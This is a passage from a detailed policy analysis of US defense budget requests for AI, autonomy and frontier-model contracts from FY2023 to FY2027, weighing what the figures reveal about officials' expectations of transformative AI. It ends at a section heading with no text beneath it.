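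Deltek's $2.4 billion decline since FY2023 is the difference between what Congress enacted for FY2023 and the request for FY2025, so it doesn't necessarily mean a loss of interest in AI. Enacted and requested amounts can differ a great deal for reasons unrelated to AI. For example, DoD's FY2024 overview lists $22.4 billion enacted for science and technology in FY2023 but only $17.8 billion requested for FY2024. Comparing requests with requests avoids this problem.

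Even the inflated count is only about one-sixth of the $122 billion a year that Berg and Ho calculated for a project with the Manhattan Project's share of GDP. So although the definition is uncertain, the Pentagon's published requests for these years could not have included a project of that size under either count.

### Following one budget line to 2029

One way to avoid the problem of definitions is to follow a single budget line, whose contents are easier to check. Line 0604123D8Z pays for development work at the CDAO. The table's figures come from HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO)*, a page in a commercial database that republishes federal budget data. The Pentagon's justification book is the authority for the exact amounts.

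| Fiscal year | CDAO line, in millions | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FY2023 | $274.9 | Actual |
| FY2024 | $615.2 | Labeled "enacted", but probably the request |
| FY2025 | $371.8 | Requested |
| FY2026 | $380.9 | Planned |
| FY2027 | $378.9 | Planned |
| FY2028 | $383.3 | Planned |
| FY2029 | $392.9 | Planned |

The label on the FY2024 figure is doubtful because Congress had not yet passed that year's defense appropriations act when the FY2025 request came out. DoD explains in its overview of that request that it was still operating under a continuing resolution. If the $615.2 million is instead the amount the Pentagon requested, the next request was 40 percent lower.

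HigherGov gives no reason for this fall. A one-time purchase may have ended, or officials may have moved projects to another line. They may also have cut some of the work to stay under the spending cap. Only the last explanation would mean that officials put other priorities ahead of AI, and the amounts alone don't show which explanation is correct.

Although the AI total was $1.8 billion in both years, officials did not simply copy every part of the FY2024 request. The line fell by $243 million, while the AI total, which is rounded, can have fallen by no more than $100 million. If the Pentagon counted the whole line in both years, it must have made up at least $143 million in FY2025 by requesting more for other AI work or by counting more existing work as AI.

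Expectations of transformative AI would show up in the amounts planned for later years. The planned amount grows by 5.7 percent in total from FY2025 to FY2029, or about 1.4 percent a year. If prices rose by an illustrative 2 percent a year, the FY2029 amount would be worth about $363 million in FY2025 dollars, and the Pentagon would be planning a small cut in what the budget line could buy.

The line grows by about 6 percent a year to FY2029 if measured from FY2023, but shrinks by more than 8 percent a year if measured from FY2024. FY2025 is the best starting point for this test because it is the year of the request, and the four later amounts belong to the same plan.

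The plan doesn't show the steep growth that the public-preparation hypothesis predicts. The components wrote it after ChatGPT's release, so timing explains the lack of growth less well than it did for FY2024. But the small, steady increases may also mean that nobody had yet thought hard about the CDAO's needs in FY2028. They look more like a default projection than a forecast, because the line's funding more than doubled in one year and then fell by two-fifths in the next.

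The contents of this budget line are better evidence than its growth rate. According to HigherGov, it pays for Advana, a secure platform for working with outside developers, and a digital-services team that runs bug bounties, which reward people for finding security flaws. It also pays for AI training for staff and senior leaders, and the AI/ML Scaffolding project provides shared development tools and frameworks for testing AI. An organization would need most of these to adopt AI that others had invented, and none of them is a data center for training a leading model.

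The purchases fit the way the Pentagon classified the technology. In both years it put "trusted AI and autonomy" among its "effective adoption areas", where a vibrant commercial sector already exists. It put hypersonic weapons and directed energy (lasers and similar weapons) in a separate group of defense-specific areas, where it has to develop much of the technology itself. This classification is evidence against a plan to build frontier models with defense money. It is equally consistent with officials seeing AI as ordinary software and with their expecting companies to transform the world with it.

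The line is too small to represent the whole AI budget. Even if all of it counts toward the AI total, it is only about a fifth of the $1.8 billion requested in FY2025. The services also have their own AI programs, which could grow quickly while spending on shared infrastructure leveled off. A department that had finished building its data platform might well spend less on the platform and more on the software that runs on it.

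### Whether the spending cap explains the flat request

Pentagon officials told DefenseScoop that the figure was unchanged because of the spending cap in the Fiscal Responsibility Act, and that AI remained a top priority. Exceeding the cap would have triggered automatic cuts across the department's budget. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, said the FY2025 request focused on near-term readiness and people, but that the defense budget would have to grow in later years.

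The cap cannot explain why the Pentagon asked for only $1.8 billion in FY2024, because the act became law three months after that request. At most, the cap explains why the AI figure did not rise the following year.

If the cap was the reason, other technology accounts should also have had trouble growing. The next table compares the two requests, using the amounts DoD published for each. Some of the accounts overlap, so the amounts can't be added together.

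| Account | FY2024 request | FY2025 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole department | $842.0 billion | $849.8 billion | +0.9% |
| Artificial intelligence | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion | None after rounding |
| Research, development and testing | $145.0 billion | $143.2 billion | −1.2% |
| Science and technology | $17.8 billion | $17.2 billion | −3.4% |
| Microelectronics | $2.6 billion | $2.5 billion | −4% |
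| Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve | $687 million | $450 million | −34% |
| Cyberspace activities | $13.5 billion | $14.5 billion | +7% |
| Office of Strategic Capital | $115 million | $144 million | +25% |
| Columbia-class submarines | $6.2 billion | $9.9 billion | +60% |

The cuts support the officials' account. The Rapid Defense Experimentation Reserve, which tests new technology with military users, lost a third of its proposed funding, and the research budget as a whole shrank. An unchanged AI request could therefore mean that officials protected AI from the cuts made elsewhere. Any protection was modest, though, because a flat amount loses value to inflation. Because the figures are rounded, the AI total could also have fallen by more than the 3.4 percent cut to science and technology.

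The cap limited only the total, so officials could still increase individual accounts. They added $1 billion for cyberspace activities and $3.7 billion for Columbia-class submarines, which will carry nuclear missiles and start replacing the current fleet in October 2030. The Office of Strategic Capital, which uses loans and loan guarantees to draw private investors into critical technologies, grew by a quarter from a small base.

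Doubling the AI request would have cost another $1.8 billion, less than half of the increase for the submarines and about a quarter of the growth in the department's total. That would have been difficult but possible. The cap therefore explains why officials did not add money to everything they considered important, but not why AI ranked below the accounts that grew. Existing contracts, a fixed retirement date for the old boats and support in Congress are probably enough to explain why the submarines ranked higher.

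The broader total for nuclear modernization would be a poor benchmark for AI because, like the AI total, it may not count the same things from year to year. It rose from $37.7 billion to $49.2 billion, but the six nuclear weapons programs that DoD lists separately account for only about $3.5 billion of that increase. The remaining $8 billion came from either growth elsewhere or a wider definition of nuclear modernization.

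The cap also led to program delays, but these are not evidence that officials expected AI to transform society before the delayed programs delivered anything. In the FY2025 request, the Pentagon slowed the Air Force's next fighter program and the Navy's equivalent, and reduced a set of Space Force demonstrations. Officials who thought AI would soon make such weapons obsolete might have made the same cuts, but DoD says in its overview that it reduced programs that would not deliver anything until the 2030s to protect its ability to fight in the near term. In the same overview, it continues work on a submarine missile due to enter service from FY2039.

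The preference for quick results also helps explain a small AI request. Officials who expected transformative AI in the 2030s would have been arguing for spending with distant, uncertain benefits in a year when the department was cutting such spending. Their proposals could have failed even if many colleagues shared their expectation.

Because a tight cap makes a flat request likely whether or not officials expect transformative AI, the flat request is weaker evidence than it would have been without one. In the earlier worked example, a flat budget lowered the estimate from 20 percent to about 15 percent. If the probability of a flat request under a tight cap were 0.7 when officials expect transformative AI and 0.8 when they don't, both invented numbers, the estimate would fall only to about 18 percent.

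### What Congress did with the requests

Congress funds budget lines rather than crosscuts, so neither year has an enacted total that corresponds directly to the $1.8 billion. To calculate one, an analyst would have to get the list of programs, which officials could not immediately supply, and look up what each program received.

For FY2024, Senate appropriators proposed adding $281 million for AI to the request. President Biden signed that year's defense appropriations act on 23 March 2024, twelve days after the Pentagon published its FY2025 request. For FY2025, Congress passed a full-year continuing resolution instead of an ordinary defense appropriations act. The resolution became law on 15 March 2025, more than five months after the fiscal year began.

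The late passage of the FY2024 appropriations act may also explain why the two AI requests were identical. Wildavsky's model starts from the last appropriation, but officials had none for FY2024 when they prepared the FY2025 request. The previous request was the obvious substitute, which made a second $1.8 billion more likely whatever they thought about AI.

The Pentagon may have requested less than it wanted, counting on additions like the Senate's $281 million. But even if Congress had granted the full request and that addition, the total would have been about $2.1 billion, or a quarter of 1 percent of the $842.0 billion the Pentagon requested for FY2024.

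## Breaking down the $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026

The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in FY2026, more than seven times its AI total for either of the two previous years. The figure is a crosscut, a total of spending from across the budget, and most of it is for drones and uncrewed vessels. Some reports wrongly presented it as the first dedicated budget line for AI.

### A question about AI and an answer about autonomy

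The figure became public at the budget briefing of 26 June 2025. The Department of Defense's transcript, *Background Briefing on FY 2026 Defense Budget*, records that a DefenseScoop reporter asked for the total AI request and how it compared with 2025. A senior defense official replied that this was the first year the department was "calling out specifically our autonomy line in its own section", and gave the $13.4 billion total and its breakdown. The official did not give an AI total or a comparison with 2025. A Navy official added that AI is part of many of the Navy's weapon systems, then also discussed autonomy.

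Later in the briefing another reporter asked how much the department was investing in offensive drones. The senior official referred back to the $13.4 billion and said it was largely for those platforms. Officials had given the same total in answer to a question about AI, but it fits the question about drones much better.

Autonomy means that a vehicle or weapon can carry out tasks without continuous human control. An aircraft that follows a programmed route has some autonomy, even without a frontier model. In its slides on the request, DoD calls the category "Autonomous & Remotely Operated Systems", so it also covers aircraft that human pilots fly remotely.

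MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, reported that the Pentagon had "dedicated a separate budget line for autonomy and AI systems". The official used the word "line", which makes this an easy mistake, but did not say that the total was for AI. Defense Daily's *DoD Says Budget Request Includes $13 Billion For Autonomy And Related Systems* more accurately describes the funding as a category.

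For *Pentagon spreads autonomy funding across 348 budget lines in FY-26 request*, an Inside Defense article, Sherman (2025) searched the justification documents for "autonomy", "autonomous" and "remotely operated". The terms appeared in 348 budget lines, 62 of them for procurement. If those lines held the whole $13.4 billion, they would average about $39 million each. Like Deltek's search for AI programs, this search can only approximate the Pentagon's own list, but the count would have to be hundreds of times too high for all the money to be in one line.

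What was new in FY2026, then, was the published total. The Pentagon had been buying drones for decades.

### What the parts buy

The official divided the total into five parts.

| Part | Request | Share of $13.4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Uncrewed and remotely operated aircraft | $9.4 billion | 70% |
| Surface vessels | $1.7 billion | 13% |
| Software and other enabling work | $1.2 billion | 9% |
| Underwater systems | $734 million | 5% |
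| Ground vehicles | $210 million | 2% |

The transcript misprints the underwater amount as $7.34 million. DefenseScoop's reporter asked the question, and its article *Billions for new uncrewed systems and drone-killing tech* gives $734 million, as do Defense Daily and MeriTalk. With the correct amount, the parts add up to $13.24 billion, $156 million less than the total. The official gave the total and the three largest parts only to the nearest $100 million, so rounding can explain this gap but not the gap of almost $900 million that the misprinted amount would leave.

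The Navy official listed three MQ-25s, uncrewed tankers that fly from aircraft carriers and refuel other aircraft in the air, among the purchases in the Navy's autonomy total. A test version refueled a crewed fighter on 4 June 2021, according to Defense Daily, almost eighteen months before ChatGPT's release. The price of an MQ-25 covers an engine, wings and fuel tanks as well as flight software, and the Navy could want the aircraft simply because it lets fighters fly farther.

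The Collaborative Combat Aircraft is closer to what people usually mean by military AI. It is an uncrewed jet meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, and its software has to make some decisions in flight. An Air Force official said the FY2026 request for it was $807 million. The money is meant to speed up the aircraft's development, continue work on its autonomy and let experimental units try out ways of using it. Even for this aircraft, the published amount does not separate spending on software from spending on the jet.

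The $1.2 billion for enabling work is the part most likely to fund AI. The senior official described it as autonomy software and anything else that lets the different systems operate together "with a central brain". Even if all of it went to advanced AI, it would be about 1 percent of the $122 billion a year that Berg and Ho calculated for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

But the $1.2 billion doesn't cover all of the Pentagon's AI spending. Programs like the Collaborative Combat Aircraft pay for some of their own software, and much AI work is unrelated to vehicles. At the same briefing, the senior official mentioned $200 million for automation and AI to speed up the department's financial audits, which is unlikely to be counted in a category for drones. The $13.4 billion therefore omits some AI spending, even though much of it goes to things other than AI.

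Recent combat is enough to explain much of the interest in drones. The Navy official said two carrier groups in the Middle East were fighting every day and that the Navy was learning from it. DefenseScoop notes that attack drones often cost far less than the missiles used to shoot them down. The Army was also selective about which drones it wanted. It stopped investing in the Gray Eagle, an older and larger model, and planned to equip five brigades with loitering munitions, which circle an area and then crash into a target.

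These choices fit the hypothesis that officials see AI as a military technology, though not perfectly, because a cheap drone can change a battlefield even if a person steers it all the way to the target. They are very weak evidence about whether officials expect transformative AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a drone request of this size had a 60 percent probability if officials expected transformative AI and a 50 percent probability if they didn't. An observer who initially saw a 20 percent chance that officials expected it would raise that estimate to about 23 percent.

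### Comparing autonomy in 2025 and 2026

The $1.8 billion for FY2025 and the $13.4 billion for FY2026 measure different things, so the 644 percent difference between them does not represent one year's growth. A Navy official put the service's FY2026 total for uncrewed systems at $5.3 billion, $2.2 billion more than in FY2025. The FY2025 amount was therefore $3.1 billion, which is $1.3 billion more than the AI total for the entire Pentagon that year. Unless the Navy had asked for far less than it received, much of its autonomy spending must have been outside the AI total, and the FY2026 category brought that spending in.

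The Navy's increase of about 71 percent is the closest thing to a like-for-like comparison. If autonomy funding had grown at the same rate across the department, the FY2025 equivalent of the $13.4 billion would have been about $7.8 billion. This estimate is only illustrative, because the other services gave no comparable totals at the briefing. The Navy official did not specify whether the FY2025 figure was requested or enacted, or whether both years' figures covered the same programs.

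An increase of 71 percent is still a large departure from Wildavsky's default. How much an observer can infer from it about what officials wanted depends on what they had to give up.

### Where the extra money came from

The $13.4 billion combines discretionary and reconciliation money, according to DoD's slides, which do not show the split. The Department of Defense's *Fiscal Year 2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* (2025) lists what the department wanted from the reconciliation bill, which makes it possible to estimate the split. The items plainly for uncrewed or autonomous systems add up to about $4.4 billion. The largest are $2.0 billion for small and medium surface vessels, $681 million for underwater vehicles and $678 million for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

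This estimate is probably a little high. The $2.0 billion for surface vessels exceeds the $1.7 billion that the official gave for all surface systems, so either some of those vessels were outside the category or the amounts changed between June and July. If surface vessels are capped at $1.7 billion, reconciliation accounts for about $4 billion, or 30 percent, of the autonomy request, compared with 12 percent of the whole department's request.

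Autonomy therefore relied unusually heavily on reconciliation money, which came on top of the normal budget. The discretionary request was no larger than the amount enacted for FY2025, so a program could grow within it only if others shrank. Autonomy faced some competition for the reconciliation money too, because the department also wanted $24.9 billion of it for the Golden Dome missile-defense program and $30.6 billion for shipbuilding, but a robotic boat funded this way did not have to replace an existing program.

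The Navy's uncrewed ships, underwater vehicles, tankers and related research in the reconciliation list come to roughly $2.7 billion after the same adjustment, more than the Navy's whole increase. If the Navy counted all of these items, its discretionary request for autonomy would have been about $2.6 billion, down from $3.1 billion the year before.

The increase depended on a one-time source of money, which the House committee had helped to allocate. That does not mean the Navy had tried to cut autonomy and Congress rescued it. The senior official described the request as "one budget, two bills" and said the department had planned for the full $961.6 billion. Officials who expected both bills to pass could move a robotic ship from one to the other without making it a lower priority.

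### AI in the reconciliation law

The reconciliation law, Public Law 119-21, is better evidence about AI than the autonomy total because several of its items name AI and state an amount. Congress provided the Pentagon with $1.42 billion under six such items. The table shows them beside the department's July list for FY2026.

| Item | Pentagon's FY2026 list | Law |
|---|---|---|
| AI and autonomy in naval shipbuilding | No separate entry | $450 million |
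| "Artificial intelligence ecosystem" | $250 million | $250 million |
| AI at Cyber Command | $500 million | $250 million |
| Automation and AI for financial audits | No separate entry | $200 million |
| AI for attack drones and naval systems | $145 million | $145 million |
| AI at the Test Resource Management Center | No separate entry | $124 million |
| Total | $895 million | $1,419 million |

Congress gave another $115 million for AI in nuclear security to the National Nuclear Security Administration, which belongs to the Department of Energy.

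The two columns cover different periods. The list is for one fiscal year, while the money in the law is available until 30 September 2029. The senior official called reconciliation "ten-year money" at the briefing, but the final law allows less than half that time. If the money for the six items were spread evenly over FY2026 to FY2029, it would come to about $355 million a year, or less than 0.04 percent of the FY2026 request.

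Even with the text of the law, people count AI spending differently. ETO AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 20005* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, gives an AI total of $1.219 billion for one section of the law. The items it names add up to $1.019 billion, including $250 million for a digital test environment that Congress did not describe as AI.

Almost half of the $1.42 billion is for building ships and auditing accounts. Using AI to plan welding or match invoices treats it as an ordinary tool. Most of the rest is for cyber operations, drones and testing, which fits the military-technology hypothesis. The $124 million item for the Test Resource Management Center, which oversees the Pentagon's test ranges, doesn't specify whether the money is for testing AI or for using AI to test other things.

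None of the six items explicitly funds a large data center, access to unreleased models or the protection of leading companies' model weights, which were among the signs of public preparation for transformative AI. The "ecosystem" item is vague enough to include computing, but its $250 million is about 0.2 percent of one year's spending on a project the size of the Manhattan Project, and too little to train a leading model and keep training its successors. Separate contracts for frontier models are a different kind of evidence, because the government can buy access to a model without paying for the machines that trained it.

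Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, included a new $5 million AI project in its ordinary FY2026 request, out of $1.3 billion for research and development, according to DefenseScoop's *Cyber Command creates new AI program in fiscal 2026 budget*. In the reconciliation list, the department wanted a hundred times as much for the command's AI work. Depending on which amount they saw, an observer could conclude that officials were running a small trial or that they were in a hurry. DefenseScoop also reports that the project followed pressure from Congress for an AI roadmap, so it may reflect legislators' views more than the command's.

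The law provides about $10 billion for drones, robotic vessels, loitering munitions and the factories that make them, seven times what it provides for items labeled AI. The largest items are $2.1 billion for medium surface vessels, $1.5 billion for small ones and $1.4 billion to expand the industry that makes small drones. Legislators might have voted for all of this because they expected AI to transform society, or because they had watched cheap drones destroy tanks in Ukraine.

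### What Congress provided in the ordinary budget

The $13.4 billion is the amount requested for autonomy, not the amount the United States spends on it. The reconciliation law covers the smaller part of the request, and the rest depended on the FY2026 appropriations act. To find how much of the request survived, an analyst would have to look up each program, as with the AI totals of earlier years, and also separate the autonomy work from everything else in the budget line. Sherman's 348 lines would be a starting point for that search.

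The FY2026 authorization act cannot fill the gap. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the act's subtitle on AI and related provisions elsewhere in it. These provisions show that legislators were paying attention to AI, but they do not provide the money.

### A budget for one year

At the June briefing, a reporter asked for the Navy's 30-year shipbuilding plan. The Navy official replied that a longer plan was difficult to provide because the justification books would show a one-year budget. Another reporter asked what the Pentagon's total would be in FY2027, when it could not count on a second reconciliation bill. The senior official said the team had not yet discussed it, but expected the national defense budget to stay at $1 trillion unless the President changed his mind.

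For FY2026, there is no official figure for the same category in the year before to compare with the $13.4 billion, and no plan for the years after. This removes one of the best tests of what officials expected. For FY2025, the CDAO's development line could be followed to FY2029, and it showed that officials planned almost no growth. Autonomy funding could have dropped to around $9 billion once the reconciliation money ran out, stayed level, or doubled by 2030. The FY2026 request is consistent with all three, even though a drop would suggest a one-time purchase of drones and a doubling would suggest a lasting change in how the armed forces fight.

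A single year's budget can be misleading. The Air Force official said that retiring all 162 remaining A-10 attack aircraft would cost $57 million in FY2026 and that the savings would come in later years, so giving up an entire fleet looks like a small expense in a one-year budget. The first payment on a very large data center could look just as small, because land and design cost little compared with the chips that would be installed later.

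Without later-year plans, it is also harder to tell whether officials were beginning to doubt the value of weapons that would still be in service in the 2040s. The FY2026 request gives little sign that they were. The Pentagon requested $3.5 billion for the F-47, a new crewed fighter, more than four times the amount for the uncrewed jets meant to fly with such aircraft. The Navy requested more than $600 million in early funding for another aircraft carrier, which would normally serve for about fifty years.

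Officials cut some major programs, but for reasons unrelated to AI. They held the Navy's next fighter to $74 million because they thought industry could rush only one such aircraft at a time. They canceled the E-7 radar plane because its price had risen from $588 million to $724 million per aircraft, they doubted it would survive in contested airspace, and they preferred to put sensors in space. A five-year plan might have shown uncrewed aircraft replacing crewed ones toward 2030, but the FY2026 request shows the Pentagon buying both.

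## Reading the money for access to frontier models

In June and July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $800 million in total with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which all build frontier models. It committed about $8 million at signing. Both amounts come from official notices, but either one alone gives a badly misleading picture of how much the department was prepared to pay.

### From pilots to a department-wide service

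The Pentagon first explored military uses of generative AI (models that produce text, images or code) through Task Force Lima, which closed in December 2024. That month the CDAO announced the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, a partnership with the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military. According to CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell*, the Cell is meant to speed up the use of new AI tools, including frontier models. It prioritizes pilots in the warfighting and management areas that the task force identified.

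The Pentagon announced the OpenAI agreement on 16 June 2025 and the other three on 14 July. Each is an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most procurement rules and which agencies often use for prototypes. CDAO (2025) described the goal as "agentic" workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps instead of answering one question.

The FY2025 request included no frontier-model purchase, and neither the Cell nor the agreements existed when officials published it in March 2024. The first payments still came from FY2025 research money, because an office with a general development budget can buy things that weren't planned in its request.

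GenAI.mil, which opened in December 2025, gives the department's staff access to commercial frontier models through one platform. Stanley (2026), the CDAO's head, told a House subcommittee in *Written Statement for the Record* that the platform had more than 1.2 million users by May 2026. They had deployed over 60,000 AI agents, and more than 30,000 people had been trained. Stanley puts the number of potential users at over three million, so the platform had reached about 40 percent of them in half a year. However, a "user" may be someone who logged in once, and only about one in forty had been trained.

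Before this rollout, the department had moved the CDAO down a level. In 2025 the office stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary and became part of the office of the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that this could sideline AI, according to Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), but Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting deputy head, said it let the office move faster. The growth of GenAI.mil supports his view, at least for chatbots.

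### What the $200 million ceilings mean

Each agreement has a ceiling of $200 million. The Department of War's notice for OpenAI lists $1,999,998 obligated at signing, about 1 percent of the ceiling. Its notice for the other three companies, *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025), lists the same amount for each, with xAI under the name AIQ Phase LLC. The four obligations total $7,999,992.

Such a small first commitment is normal for some kinds of contract. The table compares the AI agreements with other awards in the July notice.

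| Award | Maximum value | Obligated at signing | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each frontier AI agreement | $200.0 million | $2.0 million | 1% |
| Maintenance at Tinker Air Force Base (KTH Services) | $419.4 million | $301,308 | 0.07% |
| Maintenance at the same base (Alutiiq) | $464.1 million | $15,000 | 0.003% |
| Systems analysis (BAE Systems) | $172.4 million | $9.3 million | 5% |
| Bomb racks for patrol aircraft (L3Harris) | $34.4 million | $34.4 million | 100% |

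The AI agreements have high spending ceilings, and the Pentagon pays for work as it orders it. A ceiling lets officials buy more without starting a new contract, and setting it high commits them to almost no spending. The Air Force buys maintenance at Tinker the same way because it doesn't know how many roofs will need repair by 2031. The Navy can commit the full price at once when it knows what it wants, such as 31 sets of bomb racks.

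The short schedule made the ceilings look more like serious spending plans. Breaking Defense (2025) pointed out that OpenAI's work was due to finish in July 2026, whereas many of the Pentagon's large IT contracts spread their headline amounts over several years, sometimes a decade. To spend $200 million in thirteen months, the Pentagon would have had to add money to the contract quickly.

It did not do so for OpenAI under this agreement. HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a page of contract data last updated on 31 March 2026, lists total obligations of $2.0 million. By then officials had extended the end date by a year, to 15 June 2027, and raised the potential value by one dollar, to $1,999,999, presumably as a clerical adjustment. That value is far below the announced ceiling, probably because it covers only the work that the parties have agreed on so far.

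HigherGov's *HQ08832590014* also lists $2.0 million for Anthropic, but as of August 2025, a month after signing. Anthropic described its agreement as lasting two years, which matches the database's end date of July 2027 and not the July 2026 completion date in the official notice. The notice gives only the initial $1,999,998 each for Google and xAI, not any money they may have received later. The claim that the Pentagon spent 1 percent of the $800 million is therefore accurate for the day of signing. It was still accurate for OpenAI's agreement nine months later, but is unproven for the four agreements together after the day of signing.

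Money can also reach the same companies through other agreements. Cyber Command signed a separate one-year agreement with OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training" and obligated $3.5 million, according to HigherGov's *HB00012690001*. That is more than OpenAI had received under its better-known agreement. The law also lets the Pentagon give a company a production contract without a new competition if the company completes a prototype project that it won competitively. A successful pilot could therefore lead to a large purchase under a different contract number, and the original agreement would still show $2.0 million.

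### The budget lines behind the agreements

The award notices specify FY2025 research, development, test and evaluation funds, but no budget line. The Pentagon requested $371.8 million for the CDAO's main development line that year, and about 2 percent of that could have covered all four opening payments. *Breaking Down the DOD's Chief Digital & AI Office Budget for FY25* (Martin, 2025) gives a much lower figure for the office, $139.9 million. That can't be the CDAO's whole budget, since it is less than half of the request for this one line.

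The connection is clearer for FY2026. HigherGov's *Alpha-1 Development Activities* describes line 0604133D8Z, which includes an initiative called Frontier AI. The initiative funds prototypes with generative AI companies and military commands, and helps the department buy models centrally for networks at several classification levels.

The Pentagon requested $582.6 million for Alpha-1, eleven times the $53.3 million that Congress enacted for FY2025. Part of the increase came from moving existing work, so it is weaker evidence that officials wanted something new than Wildavsky's model of budgeting would otherwise suggest. HigherGov describes one of the line's major projects as a realignment as well as an expansion, and its *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities* shows another of the office's lines at zero in the same request. If officials had also moved into Alpha-1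 the $380.9 million that they had earlier planned for the CDAO's development line in FY2026, the real increase would have been about $148 million.

Besides frontier models, Alpha-1 funds labeled data, simulation, testing tools, recruitment, and a cloud service that supports operations with Ukraine and joint development with Australia and Britain. HigherGov lists no separate amount for Frontier AI. Treating the whole line as the price of access to frontier models would repeat the mistake in Deltek's keyword count.

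Some access comes through software that the Pentagon buys for other reasons. CDAO's July 2025 announcement lists an Army workspace run by Ask Sage and models built into Advana and the Maven Smart System. Maven is Palantir's software for finding targets and directing operations, and according to Stanley, it has more than 50,000 users. PubKGroup's summary of a DefenseScoop report says the FY2027 request includes over $1.5 billion to expand access to Maven. That is nearly 190 times what the Pentagon obligated when it signed the four company agreements, although much of the money would pay for Palantir's software and engineers.

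By contrast, GovCIO quotes the FY2027 request's promise of continued support for GenAI.mil, which has no amount attached. The service with the most users therefore has no published funding figure, and the largest published sum is for a command system in which models are only one part.

### How a low price can go with high expectations

AI companies were charging the government almost nothing for their models. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole government, arranged for agencies to get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 each (GSA, 2025). Within a week it got the same price for Anthropic's Claude, for all three branches of government. In September xAI offered its Grok models for $0.42 per organization, which GSA called the lowest price to date.

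The companies had good reasons to charge only $1. Federal technology spending is about $140 billion a year (Fortune, 2026), and employees who learn to work with one model may later want to keep it. The price therefore reflects how much the companies wanted customers, not the most that an agency would have paid.

That amount could be very high. OpenAI claims that Pennsylvania state employees in a pilot saved about 105 minutes a day on routine tasks. As a supplier, OpenAI has an interest in a high number, so this estimate uses a tenth of it, about ten minutes. If an hour of a Pentagon employee's time costs $50 and a year has 220 working days, both invented figures, ten minutes a day is worth about $1,800 a year per person, or $2.2 billion for 1.2 million people. Even if only one user in ten saved that time, the benefit would be $220 million a year, more than the full ceiling of one agreement.

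Prices also fall quickly for a given level of ability. OpenAI charged developers $30 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. In July 2024 it charged $0.15 for GPT-4o mini, which scored only a few points lower on a widely used test of general knowledge. With a price drop that large, an office could use fifty times as much AI and see its bill fall by three-quarters. It is also unwise to commit money early when the same sum will buy much more a year later, so officials who expect rapid progress have more reason to wait.

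In September 2026, as the introductory prices began to expire, GSA announced discounted access to ChatGPT with charges based on how much employees use it. Future bills under this kind of pricing should therefore be better evidence of demand than the 2025 bills, though still poor evidence of expectations about AI's effect on society.

Stanley gave another reason for spending little. He told Congress that his office "must not outspend" private industry and should harness its work instead, citing over $120 billion raised by frontier laboratories in 2025 and more than $400 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure. An official could make this argument whether they expected companies to build transformative AI or thought of AI as the next generation of office software.

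### What officials might buy if they expected more

All of this explains a small bill for models already on sale, but not a failure to secure future models. Officials who expected AI to transform society within ten years might fear that a company would keep its best system for itself, run short of computing power in a crisis, or lose its model weights to a foreign intelligence service. A $1 subscription protects against none of these, so those officials would have reason to pay for priority access, reserved computing, secure weights and staff who can tell what a new model can do.

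There is little public sign of priority access. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security*, OpenAI said it would offer the Pentagon custom models for national security "on a limited basis", and agencies would get its latest models. But the four award notices mention only prototypes. Each notice is a single paragraph, so the full agreements could contain more, but $2 million would be a very low price for guaranteed access to unreleased models.

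The evidence on computing is mixed. Google's offer included its own AI chips and "air-gapped" systems (ones with no connection to outside networks) that the government has authorized for secret and top-secret work, according to TechRepublic's *Four AI Powerhouses Land $200M Pentagon Contracts to ‘Support US Warfighters’*. Alpha-1 also supports computing infrastructure. Both let the Pentagon run models on sensitive data, as the military-technology hypothesis predicts, but neither is described as capacity the Pentagon can claim ahead of other customers. Stanley's testimony includes much larger plans for government-owned computing, but these appeared only after the three requests at issue.

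An air-gapped system protects only the copy of a model inside it, and HigherGov's account of Alpha-1 lists nothing for protecting the company's own copies. The budget of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at companies that do classified work, might also show such spending. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) shows the agency's development funding for its industrial-security computer system falling from $33.9 million in FY2026 to $19.8 million in the request. This is weak evidence, because research accounts leave out most of the people who inspect companies, and the software project may be nearing its end.

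Alpha-1 pays for tools to test AI. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued in 2025 that the CDAO's frontier projects also needed independent assessment of the companies' claims. In an article the institute republished, she said such assessment has always been a core requirement for military systems. As an example of the risk, she cited xAI's Grok praising Hitler after a change to its instructions. Her concern was whether the products were fit for use, which matters even if AI never becomes transformative.

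The FY2027 request cuts funding for the Pentagon's independent office for operational testing by two-thirds, from $336.1 million in FY2026 to $112.4 million. The office tests ships and missiles as well as software, so the cut is not aimed at AI, and the Commerce Department has its own center for evaluating frontier models. Still, these testers would have been useful to a department preparing for AI systems of unknown ability.

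The missing items are stronger evidence than the small obligations. Companies gave away chatbots but made no similar offer for counterintelligence or a government evaluation team, so falling prices can't explain why such spending is hard to find. A lack of money can't explain it either, because the 200 specialists in the earlier example would cost roughly a tenth of the Alpha-1 request. The absence of this spending counts most against the public-preparation hypothesis and somewhat against the left-to-companies hypothesis, which predicts that the government would help companies guard their weights. Classified spending could weaken both conclusions.

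### The dispute with Anthropic

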